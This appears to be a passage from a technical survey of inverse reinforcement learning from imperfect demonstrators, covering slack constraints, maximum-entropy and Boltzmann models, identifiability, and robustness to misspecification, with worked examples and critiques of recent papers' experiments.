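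The 2024 linear programming paper by Kim and colleagues limits rewards to between −1 and 1, which doesn't solve the problem because it sets a maximum size but no minimum. The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues requires the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, and notes that using any other scale requires rescaling the slack to match. This excludes the reward of 0.04 for going back and 0 for everything else, but still allows an equivalent reward. A reward of 0.28 for going back and 0.24 for each of the other three pairs adds up to 1, and the demonstrator again loses exactly 0.02. More generally, if no entry of a non-negative reward exceeds ε, every return lies between 0 and ε, so the reward is feasible for any demonstrator.

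ε is best judged relative to the difference in return between the best and worst policies. With the rewards 1, 0, 2 and 0, this difference is 1.5, so an ε of 0.02 is 1.3% of it. With the rewards 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.28, the difference is 0.02, so the same ε equals the whole difference.

Requiring the best and worst policies' returns to differ by exactly 1 would make ε a fraction of that difference, but a linear program can't impose this requirement because the resulting set of rewards isn't convex. It can instead require the demonstrator's return to exceed a baseline policy's by exactly 1, which is a single linear equation and makes the difference at least 1. Known comparisons between demonstrators can also guarantee a minimum difference. Kim and colleagues (2026) prove that these comparisons add up along a chain. If one demonstrator beats a second by at least 0.1, and the second beats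 a third by at least 0.2, then the best and worst policies differ by at least 0.3 under every feasible reward.

Lazzati and colleagues grade each reward by the demonstrator's loss under it, without fixing a slack in advance. They also analyse a multiplicative version of this grade. A ratio of returns has the advantage of staying the same when the reward is rescaled, but adding a constant to the reward still changes it.

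### A slack that shrinks with the data

The 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues gives two reasons for allowing a margin. Estimates from finite recordings contain errors, so even the true reward of an optimal demonstrator may violate the exact condition. The observer may also want to include rewards under which the demonstrator is only nearly optimal.

They describe a trade-off in choosing how much slack to allow. The slack adds directly to the error in their guarantee, so a smaller value keeps the demonstrator closer to optimal under the recovered reward. But if the slack is too small, the method can return a trivial reward. The linear program returns no error when this happens, because zero reward satisfies the constraints at any slack. They suggest shrinking the slack in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded runs, to match the sampling error.

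Their experiment used random environments with ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In every state, the true reward was 1.0 for the first action and 0.9 for the second. Each recorded run lasted 20 steps. For each sample size, they ran 200 trials and measured the distance between the optimal occupancy measure under the learned reward and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 2. The linear program generally did better than a maximum-likelihood method, and a slack of 0.001/√N did better than 0.01/√N.

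The main text calls the demonstrator an expert, but according to the appendix, its policy was a mixture of 52% the optimal policy and 48% a policy that picks the worse action. Always taking the first action is optimal whatever the transitions, so the second action has a gap of 0.1 in every state, and the demonstrator's loss is 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.048. Both slacks were smaller than this at every sample size, since the larger one starts at 0.01 and then falls. With exact occupancies, both slacks would have excluded the true reward.

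The method could still find the better action because the score depends only on which policy is optimal under the learned reward, not on the reward's size. With so little slack, only small differences between the two actions were feasible. The selection rule, which maximises the demonstrator's advantage over a uniformly random policy, then determined which action was better under the learned reward. The demonstrator took the second action 48% of the time and the random policy took it 50% of the time, so making that action slightly worse increased the demonstrator's advantage. The preference for the first action therefore came from comparing these frequencies, and the good results don't show that the slack matched the demonstrator's real loss.

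The 1/√N schedule has another problem with demonstrators like this one. More data reduces the sampling error but not the demonstrator's mistakes, so a slack that shrinks towards zero will eventually exclude the true reward. An observer who expects real mistakes needs a fixed allowance for them and a shrinking one for sampling error.

Kim and colleagues also tried adding comparisons between pairs of runs, which improved the results. Graded comparisons, which state how much better one run is, helped more than simple ones. For graded comparisons they used a slack of 0.1/√N, ten times the larger of their other two slack values. They warn that when the comparisons require strict differences, too small a slack can leave no feasible reward.

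### Several imperfect demonstrators

One imperfect demonstrator leaves a wide range of feasible rewards, but adding demonstrators with the same reward can narrow it. The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues gives each demonstrator its own slack and keeps only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's constraint. The problem is still a linear program, with one extra constraint per demonstrator and the same state values v(s) for all demonstrators.

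Suppose the observer of the three-to-one demonstrator also sees one who always stays in both states and another who always goes from X and stays at Y, each with a slack of 0.02. With the other rewards fixed as before, the feasible range of the reward for "go" shrinks from [−0.2, 0.133] to [−0.08, 0.08]. The always-go demonstrator sets the lower limit at −0.02/0.25 = −0.08, because its occupancy of (X, go) is 0.25. The always-stay demonstrator sets the upper limit in the same way. With slack, these two demonstrators force a near-tie between their policies instead of the exact tie they would force under exact optimality.

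Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. It shrinks the set exactly when the newcomer's loss under some currently feasible reward exceeds the newcomer's slack. Kim and colleagues give a simpler sufficient condition for rewards that add up to 1. Let n be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators used, and α the newcomer's occupancy of all other pairs. The set shrinks if the newcomer's slack is below α/n. The proof uses a reward of 1/n for each used pair and 0 for the rest, under which every earlier demonstrator is optimal and the newcomer loses α/n. For example, if the three-to-one demonstrator, who uses three pairs, is followed by a newcomer who stays at X and goes back from Y, then α is 0.25 and any slack below 0.083 shrinks the set.

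It is harder to tell whether imperfect demonstrators can reveal the rewards of an unobserved optimal one. Kim and colleagues measure the mismatch between the feasible rewards and the unobserved optimal policy, with occupancy measure d*, by the largest loss that policy can have under any reward that is still feasible. They prove two bounds on this loss, both assuming that every declared slack is large enough to keep the rewards they want to recover.

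The first bound applies when the demonstrators are close to optimal:

mismatch ≤ Σ |d(s,a) − d*(s,a)| + ε,

where d can be any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and ε is the same average of their slacks. Loss is linear in occupancy, so the averaged behaviour loses at most the averaged slack. No reward exceeds 1, so moving from d to d* changes the return by at most the sum of the differences. For example, weights of 0.6 on "always stay" and 0.4 on "always go" reproduce the three-to-one occupancy exactly. If that policy is the unseen optimal one, the mismatch is at most 0.02. But if the optimal policy is deterministic, it sits at a corner of the polytope, and an average comes close to a corner only if demonstrators close to that corner carry most of the weight.

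The second bound doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator. It guarantees a mismatch of at most δ if the data can exclude every wrong reward r̃, meaning one under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. For each r̃, there must be a reward r′ that makes the optimal policy optimal, and a demonstrator k with two properties:

- Under r′, the demonstrator's loss is between ε_k − δ and ε_k, so it has almost used up its slack.
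- Changing the reward from r′ to r̃ raises the optimal policy's return by more than it raises the demonstrator's.

The demonstrator's loss under r̃ is then the sum of three parts: the optimal policy's loss under r̃, which is more than δ; the difference between the two increases in return, which is positive; and the demonstrator's loss under r′, which is at least ε_k − δ. The total exceeds ε_k, so r̃ is infeasible. Finitely many demonstrators are enough to exclude all the wrong rewards if the condition also holds for rewards under which the optimal policy loses exactly δ.

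Kim and colleagues describe this as a requirement for sufficient coverage, but having every correct choice appear somewhere in the data isn't enough. Suppose drivers pass two junctions equally often, and the correct turn at each is worth 0.5 and the wrong one 0. One driver always turns correctly at the first junction and wrongly at the second, and another does the opposite. Each loses 0.25, which is also their declared slack. If the wrong turns were worth 0.5 and the correct ones 0, each driver would still lose 0.25. This reversed reward is therefore feasible, even though a driver who always turns correctly would lose 0.5 under it. A slack is only an upper limit on a driver's loss, so the observer can't use it to identify which half of the driver's behaviour was the mistake.

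The first property also requires the declared slacks to be nearly exact. If the observer declares a generous slack as a precaution, the demonstrator may never come close to using it up, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

### The objection to maximum-entropy fitting

The usual way to combine data from imperfect demonstrators is maximum-entropy fitting, which picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable under a model where better actions are more probable. Kim and colleagues object that this tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even if it is a mistake.

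The proof uses a single decision between two actions, the first of which is better. One good demonstrator takes the first action, say, 99% of the time and has a slack of 0.01. Several bad demonstrators always take the second action and have a slack of 1. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, so no loss can exceed 1, and the bad demonstrators' constraints exclude no reward functions. Because of the good demonstrator's constraint, a feasible reward function can favor the second action by at most about 0.01.

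Maximum-entropy fitting counts every demonstrator's choices, so a large enough group of bad ones outweighs the good one. If everyone has the same noise level, the formula shows that two bad demonstrators are enough to make the fitted reward at least 0.5 higher for the second action than for the first. Even if the good demonstrator is treated as a hundred times more sensitive to reward than the others, about 265 bad ones are enough.

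The paper makes a similar objection to methods that learn from rankings. In its example with three actions, the best action and a mediocre one both beat the worst, but the ranking method gives all of the reward to the mediocre one because it appears in more of the comparisons.

Both examples depend on the observer knowing which demonstrators to trust. If the observer had given the slack of 0.01 to one of the bad demonstrators, the feasible set would have excluded the true reward. The slack method replaces an assumption about how mistakes happen with a claim about how suboptimal each demonstrator is, so its results are only as reliable as that claim.

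### Tests in a grid world and a language model

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry an agent from one cell to another. Runs could start in any cell. Each demonstrator knew how to use certain portals and otherwise took the best route that ignored them. In the first set-up, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on, up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the second, each demonstrator knew a different single portal, so adding demonstrators increased coverage but not quality.

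Each demonstrator supplied 100 runs of 40 steps, and every slack was set to 0.1. Each score is the optimal policy's loss under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Set-up | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing quality | Slack constraints | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing quality | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Slack constraints | 0.389 | 0.043 |
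| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second set-up is more striking because no demonstrator knew more than one portal. But a constant reward would also have zero loss. A low loss shows only that the learned reward doesn't penalise the optimal policy, so the observer needs a separate check that it penalises other policies. The selection rule from the 2024 paper gives some protection because it avoids constant rewards where possible.

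The slack of 0.1 was also chosen rather than measured, and the same value applied to the demonstrator who knew every portal and to those who knew one. On a grid with 2,000 state-action pairs, a reward that sums to 1 can be spread so thinly that a slack of 0.1 cannot exclude it, so the constraints matter only for rewards concentrated on a few pairs. The selection rule favours such rewards. Without the constraints, it would put the entire reward on the one pair where the demonstrators' occupancy most exceeds the baseline's.

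The language-model experiment used arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder name for the other four. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on 2,000 problems. By the loss identity, the constraints depend only on the action gaps. The model therefore learned to predict advantages, which are the gaps with the sign reversed, and did not need separate reward and state values.

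The test measured the fraction of 200 further problems on which the model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. Random scoring would give 0.5. Over ten runs, the slack method's average rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum-entropy fitting averaged 0.323, so it usually scored the wrong answer higher.

This test measures whether the learned scores separate good answers from bad ones, but the two methods used different information. The slack method's baseline was an answer with the placeholder in every call, so its training contrasted each demonstrator's one correct tool with an entirely wrong answer. Maximum-entropy fitting used only the demonstrators' answers, in which the placeholder was common. The example of the two drivers lacked such a baseline, and comparing them with someone who always turns the wrong way would favour the true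 reward over its reverse. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the slack constraints.

### Weaker demonstrators beside an optimal one

Even if one demonstrator is optimal, weaker ones can add information, because an optimal demonstrator gives no limit on how much worse its unused actions are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* obtains such a limit from weaker demonstrators whose value from every state is below the optimum by at most a known amount ξ. This condition is stronger than a slack on the return from the start, and it doesn't include the factor 1−γ.

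If the weaker demonstrator takes an action that the optimal one doesn't, that action's gap is at most ξ divided by the discounted number of times the weaker demonstrator takes it. This limit holds from any starting state, so the observer uses the state that gives the tightest one. Suppose the three-to-one demonstrator is optimal, and a weaker one stays at X, goes back from Y and has a ξ of 0.5. Starting from Y, the weaker demonstrator goes back once and never returns, so the gap of "back" is at most 0.5. If the rewards for staying at X and Y are 1 and 2, the reward for going back must then be between 2.5 and 3. Without the weaker demonstrator, it could be any value up to 3.

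Weaker demonstrators help most when they behave differently from the optimal one but do almost as well. One who copies the optimal demonstrator adds nothing, and neither does one whose ξ is at least as large as the greatest possible loss. Learning from weaker demonstrators can also require many samples. Let π_min be the smallest probability with which they take any action they use. When ξ is smaller than π_min, the paper constructs problems where the number of samples must grow in proportion to ξ²/π_min³, so halving π_min with ξ fixed multiplies the requirement by eight.

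None of this removes a forced tie, because the optimal demonstrator still has zero slack, so "stay" and "go" remain exactly equal in value at X. An observer who doubts the tie has to allow the demonstrator some margin of suboptimality.

### Starting from a guess about the reward

The observer may already have a rough idea of the reward and want to change it only as much as the behaviour requires. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, start from such a guess, expressed as costs instead of rewards. Their exact version finds the feasible cost function closest to the guess. A solution always exists, because a constant cost makes any behaviour optimal and the class of costs they use includes every function with values between −1 and 1. Their statement that the problem has no solution when the demonstrator is suboptimal therefore can't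 be right. The problem is that the solution contains all the forced ties. In the two-state example, a guess of 1, −0.2, 2 and 0 becomes about 0.93, −0.17, 2.03 and 0, the nearest reward under which "stay" and "go" are equal.

For suboptimal demonstrators, they drop the requirement of exact optimality and minimise

α × (squared distance from the guess) + (the demonstrator's loss).

The weight α replaces ε. A large α keeps the result close to the guess, and a small one makes the demonstrator look closer to optimal. This formulation doesn't force a tie, but it can still return one. In the two-state example, ignoring the limits on the size of costs, an α of 3 moves the guess halfway to the tie and leaves "stay" better by 0.1. For any α of 1.5 or less, the result is the exact tie, because the loss has a sharp corner where the two actions are equal and the minimum stays at that corner for a range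 of weights. An observer who finds an exact tie with this method should therefore increase α and see whether the tie remains.

Junca and Leiva tested the method on a grid with costly obstacles and rewarding goals, where a wind sometimes pushed the agent off course. They produced a suboptimal demonstrator by stopping the planning algorithm early. The guess contained a random half of the obstacles and a random half of the goals. Larger values of α gave cost maps that looked more like the true one, but if α was too large, the method ignored obstacles that were missing from the guess and that the demonstrator rarely encountered. With α at 0.001 or 0.005, the resulting policy was almost the same as with no guess, although the costs were closer to the true ones.

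### Choosing ε

Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the observer has to supply the slack and may not know its value. They suggest starting with a mild value and reducing it gradually, while checking performance on held-out data and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. The 2024 paper similarly advises reducing the slack on comparisons until the feasible set becomes trivial or empty. With demonstrations alone, constant rewards always remain feasible, so the set never becomes empty and the observer needs another sign that the slack is too small.

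One such sign is the earlier check for slips, the largest advantage over a random policy that any feasible reward gives the demonstrator. For the demonstrator who goes back from Y once in a thousand visits, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, this advantage is zero when there is no slack. It rises to about 0.75 at a slack of 0.0018, then almost levels off. Each extra unit of slack adds about 416 to the advantage on the steep part, but only about 0.25 on the flat part. A steep rise like this means that a few rare actions cause most of the restriction. If the observer has reason to think those actions are mistakes, the slack should be at least large enough to reach the flat part.

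If the slack is too large, the demonstrator's behaviour no longer affects which rewards are feasible. The observer can test for this by replacing the demonstrator's occupancy measure with a random policy's and solving the problem again. If the rewards of interest remain feasible, the slack admits them whatever the demonstrator does. Another warning sign is a reward and its negative both being feasible on a scale where the difference between the best and worst policies is much larger than ε.

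Evidence from outside the recordings is better than either test. If a demonstrator slips on one in a hundred visits to X, and each slip lowers its return by 1, its loss is about 0.005, so the slack should be at least that large. The observer could also give the demonstrator a similar task with a known reward and measure how much return it loses.

An observer who can't justify any particular slack can instead use the loss identity to calculate the loss that a given preference would imply. With the other rewards fixed at 1, 2 and 0, if "go" is worse than "stay" by 1, the three-to-one demonstrator loses 0.1, which is 5% of the difference between the best and worst policies. If "stay" is worse than "go" by 1, the loss is 0.3, or 24% of the corresponding difference. Both preferences are possible, but the second requires a much less competent demonstrator.

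## Reading action frequencies as strength of preference

A slack allows "stay" and "go" to have different values, but doesn't determine which is better. Soft-optimal models assume that the demonstrator takes better actions more often. Under that assumption, the three-to-one split at X means that the demonstrator prefers staying, and it also measures how strong that preference is relative to the noise in the demonstrator's choices.

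### Two soft-optimal models

Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

π(a|s) = exp(q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(q(s,b)/λ), summed over all actions b.

Here q is the ordinary action value, and the temperature λ sets the amount of noise. (Many papers use β for 1/λ.) The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values:

ln(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = (q(s,a) − q(s,b))/λ.

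At a temperature of 1, the best action is chosen about 2.7 times as often as an action with a gap of 1, and about 20 times as often as one with a gap of 3.

Maximum causal entropy changes the demonstrator's goal instead. The demonstrator makes no mistakes, but it maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + λH, where H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) is the entropy of its choice in the current state. Entropy is zero if it always takes the same action and ln 2, about 0.69, if it splits its choices evenly between two. As Cao and colleagues show, the best policy for this goal is

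π(a|s) = exp((q_λ(s,a) − v_λ(s))/λ),

where q_λ and v_λ are "soft" values that satisfy

q_λ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v_λ(s′) and v_λ(s) = λ ln Σ exp(q_λ(s,a)/λ).

Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy differ in how they value future choices. Suppose a traveller has three equally good routes home and doesn't discount. The left road leads straight there, and the right road forks into two. Under Boltzmann rationality she is indifferent at both forks, so she takes the left road half the time and each of the other routes a quarter of the time. Under maximum causal entropy the second fork is worth an extra λ ln 2, so she takes each route a third of the time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the Boltzmann result as a bias towards paths with fewer branches.

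The survey also notes that one model explains variation as error and the other as part of the optimum. Economists have a third explanation. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the maximum causal entropy formula also describes someone who always takes the best action, but whose rewards include random shocks that the observer can't see. The traveller's split could therefore come from mistakes, a taste for variety, or perfect choices on days that differ in unrecorded ways.

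### From frequencies to rewards

Taking logarithms of the maximum-entropy policy gives λ ln π(a|s) = q_λ(s,a) − v_λ(s). Substituting the definition of q_λ and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where v is the soft value. Cao and colleagues prove that the formula also works in reverse. Given a policy in which every action has positive probability, the observer can choose any function v of the state, and the resulting reward has v as its soft value and the given policy as its optimum.

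To see why, we can substitute this reward into the equation for v_λ. The terms in the next state cancel, leaving v(s) + λ ln Σ π(a|s) on the right side, which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. The equation has no other solution. If a second solution exceeded v anywhere, the largest excess would be at most γ times itself, which is impossible for a positive number. The same argument applies if a second solution fell below v anywhere.

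The formula has the same shape as the explicit form for an exactly optimal demonstrator, with λ ln π(a|s) in place of the penalty on unused actions. For the three-to-one demonstrator at X, it gives

- r(X,stay) = −0.29λ + v(X)/2
- r(X,go) = −1.39λ + v(X) − v(Y)/2

The soft value of staying therefore exceeds that of going by λ ln 3, or about 1.10λ, for any v. Under exact optimality, the difference was zero. In the soft model, a 99-to-1 split would give a difference of about 4.60λ, and only an even split would give zero.

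The difference in immediate reward remains unknown. The table shows three rewards that fit equally well when λ is 1.

| v(X), v(Y) | Reward for staying at X | Reward for going | Difference in soft action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 0.71 | −1.39 | 1.10 |
| 4, 2 | 1.71 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| 6, 2 | 2.71 | 3.61 | 1.10 |

In the last row, going has the higher immediate reward, but staying is better in the long run because it keeps the demonstrator at X.

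If a soft-optimal demonstrator gives every action positive probability, its policy provides |A| − 1 independent odds in each state, which leaves one free number per state in the reward. This freedom is only potential shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if either soft-optimal model is correct, the data determine how the true reward ranks all policies in the same environment. An exactly optimal demonstrator with full support also leaves |S| free numbers, but every reward in that feasible set gives all policies equal value.

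The formula uses soft values, so 1.10λ isn't the ordinary action gap under maximum causal entropy. We can find that gap by choosing v so that both rewards for staying are zero. This requires v(X) = 0.58λ and v(Y) = 0, which makes the reward for going −0.81λ. Staying forever then earns zero reward, so the gap of "go" is 0.81λ. The other 0.29λ is the entropy bonus from remaining at X, where the demonstrator varies its actions. Under Boltzmann rationality there is no entropy bonus, so the ordinary gap is 1.10λ.

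### Narrowing what remains

Economists reached the same limit earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on dynamic discrete choice, the economists' version of inverse reinforcement learning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces, where the rewards of state-action pairs that never occur are also unconstrained.

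More data from the same policy can't determine v, but a known end point can. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example starts at X, makes exactly two choices and gets nothing afterwards. The future doesn't matter for the last choice, so its odds in each state give the differences in immediate reward. The odds of the first choice also depend on how much better it is to be at X than at Y for the last one, and comparing the two sets of odds at X reveals that difference. The reward is then known up to a constant. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which this works. The reward must be the same at every step, the observer must know any final reward, and the actions must lead to sufficiently varied states. (They also show that two sufficiently different environments can fix v up to a constant.)

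This method fails if the reward can change from step to step. For that case, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the reward that changes least often among those consistent with the policy. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, keeping the reward constant for as long as the policy allows before starting a new period. They prove that no consistent reward has fewer changes. Another option is to look for a reward built from as few features as possible. Both approaches rest on assumptions about what rewards are usually like, which the demonstrator's behaviour can't confirm.

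Other recent papers study estimation. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one consistent reward by least squares and proves finite-sample guarantees for it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) estimates the policy first and then recovers a normalised reward. If the demonstrator doesn't follow the assumed model, this reward is still well defined but may not be the demonstrator's own. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that with several agents, exact recovery can be impossible from a single fixed pair of policies, and aims for a reward that approximately preserves the agents' strategic behaviour.

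### Lowering the temperature

These models approach exact optimality as the temperature λ goes to zero, but the result depends on what is held fixed. If the three-to-one policy is held fixed, the soft advantage of staying is 1.10 at λ = 1, 0.11 at λ = 0.1 and 0.011 at λ = 0.01. It vanishes in the limit, and the full tie returns. More generally, if a fixed policy gives every action positive probability, every λ ln π(a|s) term vanishes and only shaping remains.

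For a fixed reward, how often a demonstrator picks the better of two actions depends on the temperature. Under Boltzmann rationality, a gap of 1.10 between the actions' values gives odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the better one at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. The demonstrator would then almost never take the worse action, so an observer who sees a three-to-one split at that temperature must infer that the two actions have almost equal values.

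### Actions the demonstrator never takes

At Y, the demonstrator goes back with probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. No finite reward produces this behaviour at any positive temperature, so the theorem doesn't apply. If we instead assume the demonstrator is exactly optimal, any sufficiently low reward for "back" explains the behaviour.

The usual repair is to assume that the demonstrator would occasionally go back and to give "back" a small probability, but the inferred strength of the preference then depends on the probability chosen. A probability of one in a hundred puts "back" 4.6λ below "stay", and one in a million puts it 13.8λ below. If the observer trades this preference off against the one at X, it counts as about four times as strong in the first case and about thirteen times as strong in the second.

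A bound is safer. After 50 visits to Y without a trip back, the probability of going back is at most about 5.8% with 95% confidence, so "stay" is better by at least 2.8λ. After 500 such visits, this minimum difference rises only to 5.1λ. An unused action gives an inequality, as it does under exact optimality, but here the inequality includes a minimum difference.

One trip back in a thousand visits made every action tie under exact optimality, but under a soft-optimal model it is evidence that "back" is 6.9λ worse than "stay". This figure is imprecise, since a second trip back in the same thousand visits would lower the estimate by about 0.7λ, but a single slip can no longer turn a strong preference into indifference.

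### When the model is wrong

No one expects a person to follow either formula exactly, so the important question is which departures from it an observer can afford. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The observer assumes a model f, while the demonstrator actually follows g. If the true reward is R, the observer sees g(R) and infers some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). They say that f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

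- Whenever f(R′) = g(R), the rewards R′ and R are equivalent.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
- If f gives two rewards the same policy, those rewards are equivalent.
- f and g are different.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors each model tolerates.

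| Observer's model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if all actions have positive probability and the most frequent ones are exactly the best ones | Wrong temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Wrong temperature only |

In the exact optimality model f, the observer is given every optimal action in each state, but not how often each is taken. This model is not robust to any other model g when equivalence means having the same optimal policies. Suppose it were robust to g, and take any reward R. By the second condition, some R′ has f(R′) = g(R). By the first, R′ and R have the same optimal policies, and therefore the same optimal actions in each state, so f(R′) = f(R). Hence g(R) = f(R) for every R, so g is the same model as f.

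A false tie is an instance of this result. A single slip adds a wrong action to the list, which contains no irrelevant detail that could absorb the error. The ranking fails even without an error, because a list of optimal actions doesn't generally show how bad the others are. (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes an exception for one state with two actions.)

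Boltzmann rationality is more robust because the observer infers that the most frequent action in each state is the best one. This is correct for many kinds of demonstrator, including one that chooses the wrong action 1% of the time regardless of the stakes. But the observer can still misjudge how strong the preferences are. If this demonstrator has two actions in each state, the observer infers a gap of 4.6λ between their values everywhere, even if a mistake lowers the return by 0.1 in one state and by 3 in another. An error in the temperature λ only rescales the reward, so it preserves the ranking.

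Skalse and Abate place maximum causal entropy between the other two. Its weakness is that a demonstrator who follows it may take a worse action more often than a better one to keep its options open. Suppose the demonstrator stays 55% of the time at X and always stays at Y. Under Boltzmann rationality, staying at X is better than going by 0.20λ. Under maximum causal entropy, going is better by the same amount, because a demonstrator who valued variety would have stayed at X more often if staying were just as rewarding. The two models rank the actions differently whenever the probability of staying at X is between 50% and about 61.8%, but they give the same ranking at 75%.

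### Limits of the theorems

These results assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly and that every state is reachable. They also require every action to have positive probability, so they do not cover the demonstrator at Y, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action that never appears as merely rare. If so, the inferred best action is still right and only the size of the preference is arbitrary.

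The theorems also cover the worst case, so a model that isn't robust may still give the right answer for a particular reward. All the tolerance in the table disappears if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace equivalence with a distance between rewards that runs from 0 for the same ranking of policies to 1 for the opposite ranking. With this distance, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that in any environment where actions affect the next state, even the smallest error in the discount factor can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more.

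The reason is potential shaping. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.5 and the observer assumes 0.51. Shaping with a potential of 100 at Y and 0 at X doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour. But at 0.51 it amounts to an extra reward of 1 for every arrival at Y, and a potential of −100 at Y amounts to a penalty of 1. With large enough potentials, this term outweighs everything else, so two rewards can be almost opposite for the observer and still produce identical behaviour. Whatever the observer infers will be far from at least one of them. A small error in the discount factor matters less if the observer has good reason to think that rewards are modest in size.

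Small errors in the observed policy can also have large effects, mainly when the rewards are tiny compared with λ. A split of 50.1 to 49.9 and its reverse are almost the same behaviour, yet they imply opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such cases by setting a minimum size for the reward.

### Habits, scale and similar options

Suppose the traveller from the first example is indifferent between the two roads and takes the left one three times in four out of habit. An observer who assumes exact optimality correctly infers that she is indifferent, while one who assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly infers a preference of 1.10λ for the left road. The robustness theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires equally good actions to be equally frequent.

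This mistake does no harm in the original environment if the rest of the inferred reward is right, because the two roads are equally good. But an invented preference can produce bad predictions when conditions change. Suppose λ is worth one coin, and the left road has a toll of half a coin for one day. The observer predicts that she will still take the left road about 65% of the time. If she is indifferent and notices the toll, she will take the right road.

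The observer also can't determine the value of λ from the frequencies alone, because multiplying both the reward and the temperature by ten leaves every probability unchanged. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) concludes that claims about the right temperature are meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* follows convention and sets the temperature to 1. This makes the preference at X look like an absolute value of 1.10, although it is 1.10 times the temperature.

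Action frequencies still give the ratios between preference strengths if the temperature is the same everywhere. If the traveller splits nine to one at a second fork, her preference there is 2.20λ, twice as strong as at the first. But if she pays more attention at the second fork and her temperature there is half as high, the two preferences are equal. A forced tie doesn't have this problem, because a preference of zero stays zero when rescaled.

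Similar options cause a different error. Under the softmax formula, adding an option never changes the odds between the existing ones. Suppose the traveller takes each road half the time, and the left road then gains a second, identical lane. She will probably use each lane a quarter of the time and the right road half the time. An observer who treats the lanes as separate actions will infer that the right road is worth 0.69λ more than either lane. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* defends the formula where this independence and a few other conditions are reasonable, because it is then the only consistent choice. Where the conditions aren't reasonable, it recommends models that group similar options.

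### How well the models fit people

When the reward is unrestricted, a perfect fit is not evidence for a soft-optimal model. Any policy that gives every action positive probability is optimal for some reward under both maximum causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality. Testing the model requires restricting the reward, for example by using known payoffs or a small number of parameters.

*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) provides such a test for single decisions. It reanalyses the choices of 221 people in El-Gamal and Grether's 1995 experiment, which tested whether people use evidence according to Bayes' rule. A logit model, which has the softmax form, fits the choices significantly better than the original model, in which people apply fixed cutoffs. Both models have four parameters, but three of the original model's can take only a few whole-number values, so the logit model may fit better partly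 because it is more flexible.

Repeated choices are harder to fit with a soft-optimal policy. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) compares several learning models with data from people who chose repeatedly between uncertain options. People switched between actions less often than the best-fitting standard learner with a constant, unbiased learning rate. Learners that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, or that gave more weight to confirming evidence, fit the data relatively well. A soft-optimal policy draws each action independently given the current state, so it can represent this persistence only if the state includes what the person has already seen and done.

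People's choice odds may not correspond to any reward. If someone chooses A over B at odds of 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, the softmax formula requires odds of 6 to 1 for A over C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how uneven attention can break this rule. In one of its examples, a person chooses the better item most of the time in every pair, but the odds are inconsistent across pairs, and the best-fitting reward ranks a worse item above a better one. The observer would have made fewer errors by using only which item the person chose more often in each pair.

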